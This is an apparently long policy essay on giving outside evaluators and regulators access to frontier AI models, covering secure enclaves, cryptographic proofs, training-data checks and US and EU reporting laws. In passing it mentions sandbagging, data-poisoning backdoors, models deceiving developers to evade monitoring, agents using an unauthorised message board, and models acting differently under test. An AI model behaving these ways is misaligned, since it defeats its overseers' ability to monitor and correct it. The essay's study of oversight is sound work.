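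When Longpre and colleagues wrote, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already offered some protection to people who reported security flaws. But Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who had acted in good faith, which made the protection much less reassuring to a critic. Such policies also come from computer security, so they suit someone who finds a way to read other users' chats better than someone who finds that a model gives biased medical advice. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for disclosure programmes that cover a wider range of flaws, with standard report forms and a shared centre that would pass each report to every affected developer.

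Even with a generous safe harbour, a company can waive only its own claims, so an author whose book a researcher extracts from a model could still sue. A safe harbour also doesn't give anyone deeper access. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that the gap between what a lab's employees can use and what outsiders can use may grow.

### How a secure enclave works

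Inspectors also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. When an evaluator tests a closed model through an ordinary API, the questions reach the developer's servers, and some may end up in the next model's training data, perhaps by accident. CAISI avoided this with GLM-5.2 by running the model on its own machines, which the developer of a closed model usually won't allow.

A secure enclave is a sealed environment inside a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how one works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a key for signing statements. Anyone can check a signature against certificates that the manufacturer publishes. While the enclave is running, the chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the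 enclave shuts down.

The chip also hashes each layer of software it loads, and a layer's hash would change if anyone altered that layer. It signs these hashes and sends them to both sides, a process called attestation. If the software's source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same program, an evaluator can build a copy, compute its hash, and confirm that the enclave is running only that program.

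A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets then goes as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side asks for the attestation and checks it.
3. If necessary, each side shares a fake version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
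4. The developer sends in its encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in its encrypted questions and the code that scores the answers.
5. Each side reviews the code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should get it, and shuts down.

The review in step 5 is necessary because attestation proves only which program ran. A program that emailed the test questions to the developer would still pass attestation. The agreed result also needs checking, since an evaluator could write scoring code that returned a copy of the weights.

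But the code for running a model can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other side therefore knows that the hidden code can't leak anything, even without seeing what it computes.

### The enclave pilots

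*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a first trial in 2024, run by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial put no real secrets at risk. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's private tests. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on the code and approving it.

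The first trial with real secrets on both sides came two years later. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, in an enclave. One tester, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used questions from the industry group MLCommons that no model had processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tried to make the model produce harmful content relevant to Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers.

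This was an advance, but the protection was weaker than the design was meant to provide. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge the reasons in their 2026 paper. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and software couldn't check all the hidden parts against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The evaluators also couldn't rebuild some of the system software to confirm its hash.

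Google also owned the model under test, the cloud that hosted the enclave, and the services that signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. This assurance is weaker when the cloud company is also the company under inspection. In the 2024 trial, the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified it. Google could do something similar, but it would have to put its encrypted weights on a competitor's machines.

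The paper gives no scores for Gemini, so readers learn that the method works but not how safe the model is. The test ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip, but even the smallest version of GLM-5.3 needs three. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of chips. That could create new leaks, because the timing of messages between chips may reveal something about the model. CAISI is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use the same software.

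Enclaves suit fixed tests better than investigations, in which an auditor may need to try one method after another, as the blue team in the sandbagging game did for 240 hours. In an enclave, the auditor would need the developer's approval for each new piece of code, and the request might reveal what the auditor suspects.

### Linking the audit to the product

A good score in an enclave doesn't help customers if the company then sells them a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to prevent this. The enclave computes hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes them with the score in a public log. The company has to run its commercial service in enclaves too. When a customer sends a prompt, the enclave checks that its model has the same hash as the audited one, and returns signed evidence of this with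 the answer.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of three tests. It used Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run language models. The model had to be compressed to fit into memory, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

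| | Enclave, no GPU | No enclave, no GPU | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues put the overhead at 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure matches the middle column. By their own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, so it should mostly disappear on newer hardware. NVIDIA says an enclave on its H100 chips, the kind used in the Gemini test, adds less than 5% computing overhead.

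Both sides still have to trust whoever makes the enclave. Researchers have published several attacks on enclave hardware, some of which let an attacker read protected memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false score harder to produce, but it increases the risk to the weights, because a flaw in any one of the designs could leak them.

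### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector doesn't need to trust the hardware at all. The developer proves by mathematics that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing the weights:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights. This is a short code, similar to a hash, that reveals nothing about the weights but ties the developer to them.
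2. The inspector sends the test questions, and the developer runs the model on them.
3. The developer's software expresses the whole computation as a huge set of equations. They all hold only if the answers really came from the committed weights.
4. The software turns this into a short proof, which the inspector can check without seeing the weights.

If the proof also covers the marking of the answers, the developer can use it to prove its score to anyone.

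The third step takes a lot of computation. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, calculates that a single run of the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, needs more than a billion equations. Wang's solution is to prove each layer of the network separately and link the proofs together, which is possible because each layer depends only on its own weights and the output of the layer before it. This greatly reduces the memory needed.

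*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports times for an existing system, zkLLM, on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Producing a proof took 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. If each question on a 1,000-question test needed one such proof, producing them all would take the developer's computer about four and a half days. A company could do that before a major release, but not for every answer it sends to customers.

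The paper also presents a much faster method. The developer commits to all the intermediate numbers in a run, and the inspector checks only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking took about 12. But the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it includes some of the model's weights. A developer might accept this for occasional checks, but would probably worry that an inspector could collect a lot of the model by requesting many checks.

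The largest models in these experiments have 13 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 is about 25 times as large. The developer also sees the test questions, because it runs the model. It can't train the committed model on them, but it can train its next one, so an inspector that wants to reuse a secret test is better off using an enclave. A proof also can't show that the model performed as well as it could, or that the test was a good one. The software that produces proofs can also have bugs, like the one that let people "prove" false claims about Google's quantum algorithm.

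### Checking training data by sample

A developer can commit to its training data as well as its weights. It hashes every record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains, which it publishes. If it later changed a single record, the final hash would no longer match. To show that a record belongs to the dataset, the developer reveals the record and one hash from each level of pairing. For a dataset of 3.2 billion documents, the size of OLMo 2's, that takes only 32 hashes.

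An inspector can then check a claim about the whole dataset by opening a few records. Suppose the developer says it removed all private medical records, but 1% of the documents are private medical records anyway. Each document the inspector opens at random has a 99% chance of being fine. The chance that all 300 documents in a sample are fine is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%. So the inspector finds at least one violation with probability

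1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951,

or about 95%. The size of the dataset hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. The share of bad records matters a great deal:

| Share of records that break the rule | Chance that 300 random records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1% of the records break the rule, but very weak evidence that none do. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could create a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If someone hid 250 such documents among 3.2 billion, a random sample of 300 would have about a 1 in 43,000 chance of including any of them. Searching the whole dataset for suspicious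 phrases would work much better, and a developer could run an agreed search program in an enclave so that the inspector saw only the matches.

Sampling also works only if the inspector can recognise a violation and the developer can't influence which records the inspector opens. The developer has to publish the final hash before anyone draws the sample, because otherwise it could remove the bad records first.

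The biggest gap is data that the developer never included in the commitment. A developer could train on pirated books, commit to a dataset without them, and pass every check, because the inspector draws only from the records the developer declared. To rule this out, the inspector needs evidence that the model was trained only on the committed dataset.

### Proof of training data

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to get evidence of what a model was trained on in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer commits to the data, its order, the training code and the random numbers the code uses, and saves checkpoints during training. A verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. If the declared data and code produced the later checkpoint, the verifier should get nearly the same weights.

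Repeating training takes a lot of compute, so the verifier can also use a test that needs less. A model is better at predicting text it has just trained on, but this advantage fades with later training. The verifier can therefore measure how well each checkpoint predicts the text that the developer says came just before it, and compare this with text that comes later in the declared order. If the checkpoint doesn't predict the earlier text any better, the developer probably didn't train on it at that point.

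These tests are better at exposing data that the developer declared but didn't use than small amounts that it used but didn't declare. Suppose a developer divides training into 1,000 segments and slips extra text into one of them. A verifier who reruns 30 randomly chosen segments has a 3% chance of picking that one. The memory test doesn't help much, because the verifier doesn't know what text to look for. A developer that added a lot of pirated text throughout training would be much easier to catch.

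The verifier also needs the data and the checkpoints, which developers least want to show. The verifier could work in an enclave, though repeating even a small part of a large training run would take many chips. Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need to show anything. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests a system for this on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The verifier challenges the developer with a passage of 512 tokens, and the proof takes 16 seconds for the smallest model and 131 seconds for the largest. The developer also has to commit to the weights, which takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model.

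A model about 100 times as large takes only about eight times as long to prove, but nobody could prove a whole training run this way. Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data would fill about 12 billion such passages. At 131 seconds each, one after another, the proofs would take nearly 50,000 years. For the foreseeable future, verifiers will have to rely on spot checks, which can miss small additions.

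### The security risks of access

Developers often say that giving outsiders access would endanger the model. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to specify the danger for each kind of access. They work with RUSI, a British defence think tank, and consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google supported the project.

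They rate a risk as high if the access is the main thing that makes an attack possible, medium if it helps a lot, and low if it helps only indirectly. These are some of their ratings. A dash means they didn't identify a risk of that kind.

| Access | Stealing the model | Copying how it was made | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Leaking something by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
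| Reading weights or activations | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or activations | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The table separates risks that people tend to treat as one. An inspector who reads training data can help a competitor copy the training recipe but can't take the model itself. A company worried about theft of the model could therefore show the data more freely than the weights.

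But the ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Many of their examples don't involve evaluators. In one, a contractor for Anthropic left a folder about fine-tuning open to the public. The ratings also don't show how much risk an inspector adds to what the company already accepts. Asking the model questions is rated a high risk for bypassing safeguards, but every customer can do that. A few vetted inspectors with the same access add almost no risk, unless the company gives them a version with fewer safeguards.

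Changing a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, is the riskiest kind of access in the framework, but it was also the most informative in the sandbagging game. The developer can reduce the risk of tampering by making a separate copy for the inspector and deleting it afterwards, so that the inspector's changes can't reach customers. Hurel and colleagues recommend this kind of isolated fine-tuning. The inspector could still produce a dangerous version of the model, but couldn't keep it.

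The leak of Meta's first Llama model best supports developers' fears, but Meta had given researchers the weights themselves. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves and systems that block exports for inspectors who need to work with weights, so that the inspectors have no file to pass on.

Some of the most important precautions are ordinary. A stolen password, or an account that stays open after an evaluation ends, can make almost any other attack easier. Developers can require a second login step and make accounts expire automatically. These measures are easy to add and don't limit what an honest inspector can find. The framework's contract terms need more care. One would require evaluators to tell the developer about any dangerous abilities they find within a set number of hours. That gives the developer time to fix the problem, but if the contract also barred evaluators from telling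 anyone else, the developer could keep the finding secret.

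## Reporting duties and government review

Enclaves, cryptographic proofs and visits by evaluators all depend on the developer's agreement, but a law can make an unwilling developer disclose information. So far, lawmakers have mostly required developers to publish summaries and to send more sensitive information to a government office, which keeps it confidential.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

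*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclosed about their main foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. Its 100 questions, each worth one point, cover the resources used to build a model (34 questions), the model itself (30) and its use (36).

Seven companies submitted reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

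The final average was still only about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the economic effects. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for resources. Nine of the 13 companies named their computing suppliers, but Stanford CRFM found that OpenAI did not. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

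The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall in 2025 doesn't prove that companies became more secretive overall, because the researchers changed the questions that year, keeping only nine exactly as they were and making some stricter. They also scored a different set of companies, and only half as many submitted reports. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025.

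A high score shows that a company answered the questions, not that its model is safe or its answers are true. Still, IBM's score suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one. If so, publishing rankings won't lead these companies to disclose much more.

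### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this group. Developers can meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, still has to comply with the Act.

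A developer that signs the chapter writes a framework for managing severe risks and sends it to the AI Office. By the time it releases a model, it normally also sends a model report, which explains why it considers the risks acceptable and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer publishes summaries of both documents only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

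Article 78 of the Act requires officials, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. Officials may request only what they strictly need. They can still share information with other authorities and issue warnings, but they can't publish a model report online just because they find it unconvincing.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), its duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

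A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The public reports cover models that a company offers to others. For models used only by its own staff, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. Californians therefore have no right to see the summaries for internal models, which embedded evaluators consider especially important.

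SB 53 handles redaction better. A developer that redacts a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. The original should therefore still exist if the attorney general later suspects that a company used a trade secrecy claim to hide a bad result.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The text published by the New York State Senate creates an office within the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. Large developers must pay for the office, tell it who owns them, and get its agreement if they want to report on internal models less often than every three months. The office can also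 write new rules, so it could require more disclosure later.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Published | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed | Framework, and a report with each new model | As in California |
| Sent in confidence | Full framework and model report | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | As in California |
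| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Grounds for cuts to published documents | Commercial secrets and the working of safeguards | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other laws | As in California |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

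Both states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York had planned fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but the final version brought them closer to California's. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The EU could fine a company with revenue of $10 billion about $300 million.

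### What counts as an incident

A short deadline matters only if the law covers the event. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
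3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York uses the same four categories. If a foreign spy service stole the weights of the best American model but nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to either state as a critical safety incident. The EU Code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

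The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. As far as anyone knows, it killed and injured nobody, so California's law would cover it mainly through the fourth category. OpenAI's agents used a message board that nobody had authorised, but breaking a rule isn't always deception. A company could honestly conclude that it had nothing to report, and the state might never learn that the company had considered the question.

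Congress could define reportable incidents more broadly than the states do. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with an earlier federal draft, which did not require actual harm. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers, which the state laws cover. A better law would cover both this deception and other incidents that stop short of harm. An AI regulator could learn from a model that almost escaped its developer's control, much as aviation regulators learn from planes that almost collide.

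### Protection for employees who report

A regulator may depend on employees to learn about incidents that a company doesn't report. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law or a substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true, and may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

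If the employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what the company is doing about it.

But the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but an engineer who happens to see that someone switched off a monitor may not. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. Embedded evaluators aren't covered because they aren't employees. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York will have only the state's general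 protections.

Limiting protection to reports to officials is reasonable if the officials can be trusted to investigate. The limit keeps trade secrets and dangerous details away from people who have no duty to protect them. Extending the protection to every employee would add little risk, since an engineer's report to the attorney general is as confidential as a safety researcher's.

### Government testing bodies

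Governments can also examine models themselves. The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 without giving it legal power to demand access to models. The institute works through agreements with developers, has gained early access to several leading models, and publishes some of its findings.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, recently became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

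Two former officials said the government recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described a plan, first reported by The Information, to move three senior officials there. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which runs the centre.

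The move could help if it brings the testers more money and attention, but critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House might change or bury findings to please the industry. CAISI could address that worry by publishing its results again, as it did for GLM-5.2. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the change in leadership has affected the findings.

### The unpublished federal framework

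CAISSI's private work has mattered more since President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just above the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues propose for a serious outside evaluation.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only and says that the government reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. Two weeks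 earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release of GPT-5.6.

The critics are mostly right that this works like licensing. A company that refuses a request now has good reason to expect trouble, even if no law obliges it to agree. In one way the arrangement is worse for companies than a normal licence, where the applicant knows the conditions and can usually appeal. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic had shown its model to the government in advance and worked with it to reduce the risks, but the government restricted the model anyway.

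Secrecy is dangerous whatever one thinks of this president. The Center imagines the government giving one political party early access to a powerful model and withholding it from the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but without published rules the public would struggle to find out if it did. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right have asked the White House to release the text.

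The reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to the rules on which models the government reviews, how long a review can last, who decides, and what a company can do if it disagrees, because publishing those rules would give attackers almost no help.

### Who would see what under the bills in Congress

In September ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. They asked for mandatory independent audits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. They differ in who would get to look:

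- **The FRONTIER Act** relies most on private auditors. The version introduced in July would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so officials would have to see enough to decide. A public approval would reveal the decision but not necessarily the evidence.
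- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see internal models and training as well as finished products.

The government would learn the most under the SAFE AI approach, because officials wouldn't have to wait for a company to submit a model. The public may learn more under FRONTIER if its transparency reports are substantive. Congress could combine the two by giving government evaluators a right of entry and requiring them to publish their conclusions.

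Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so some outside auditing may come sooner.

### Whether a regulator's knowledge can replace the public's

People who favour confidential reporting can point out that most of us already rely on regulators to review information we don't read ourselves, such as airline maintenance records. A regulator can study a security flaw without publishing details that would help attackers, and most people would learn little from a long technical report anyway. If officials know enough and act on it, the public can be safer without knowing the details. This argument assumes that the regulator is competent, independent and able to act.

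None of the American arrangements clearly meets all three conditions. CAISSI's entire budget would pay for about ten of Brundage and colleagues' second-level audits at the lowest estimated cost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of a requirement to test models before release depends on the agency's capacity to keep up with releases. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That is plausible, but only if the government hires enough testers and does not interfere with their work.

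Reports under California's SB 53 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office can pass them to other agencies, but the law doesn't let it stop a model's release, and only the attorney general can sue for a fine. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and asks whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. It probably isn't when the office that receives the reports can do little with them.

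The EU's AI Office is better placed to act, since it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But Europeans can't easily check how well it uses these powers, because most of what it receives is confidential.

Financial auditing is the usual model for combining secrecy with public trust. A public company in the United States shows its private records to an auditor, who publishes an opinion on its accounts. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. The board publishes its inspection reports but withholds its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls for a year, and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems. An AI regulator could copy this rule, which would give developers time to fix a weakness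 and a strong reason to do so before the deadline.

Evaluating an AI model differs from auditing a company's accounts in several ways, however. Accountants have detailed standards for measuring revenue, while evaluators still disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to deceive. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which a company's accounts can't do. And accounting fraud tends to come out eventually because the company runs out of money, whereas a dangerous model may give no such warning before it does serious harm.

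Financial auditors check accounts that the company also has to publish, so investors, journalists and rivals can look for what the auditor missed. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, shows why this helps. Its auditor had approved its accounts two weeks before it failed. The Federal Reserve later found that its own supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks, but had not forced it to fix the problems in time. Those findings were confidential, but the bank's published accounts showed about $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds, and some outsiders had noticed.

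Publicity can also do harm. Depositors who learned of the bank's losses rushed to withdraw their money, which made the bank collapse. An AI regulator that published every alarming report immediately might cause panic over a false alarm, or reveal a flaw to attackers before anyone had fixed it. These risks are reasons to delay publishing some details, but they don't justify hiding the regulator's own performance.

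A regulator can keep the details of a particular exploit or training method private, but the public still needs enough information to judge whether the regulator is doing its job. People need to know which models officials examined, how long they had, what they could see, what they decided, and whether the company complied. METR already publishes much of this information about its own work.

The state laws don't go that far. California must produce its first annual report on incidents from January 2027, and New York a year later, but both reports will contain only anonymised totals and leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets. There are so few frontier developers that almost any useful detail could identify the company, so the anonymity required by SB 53 and the RAISE Act will make the reports less informative. The states could instead name a company once it has fixed the problem,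 much as the accounting board names firms that fail to fix theirs.
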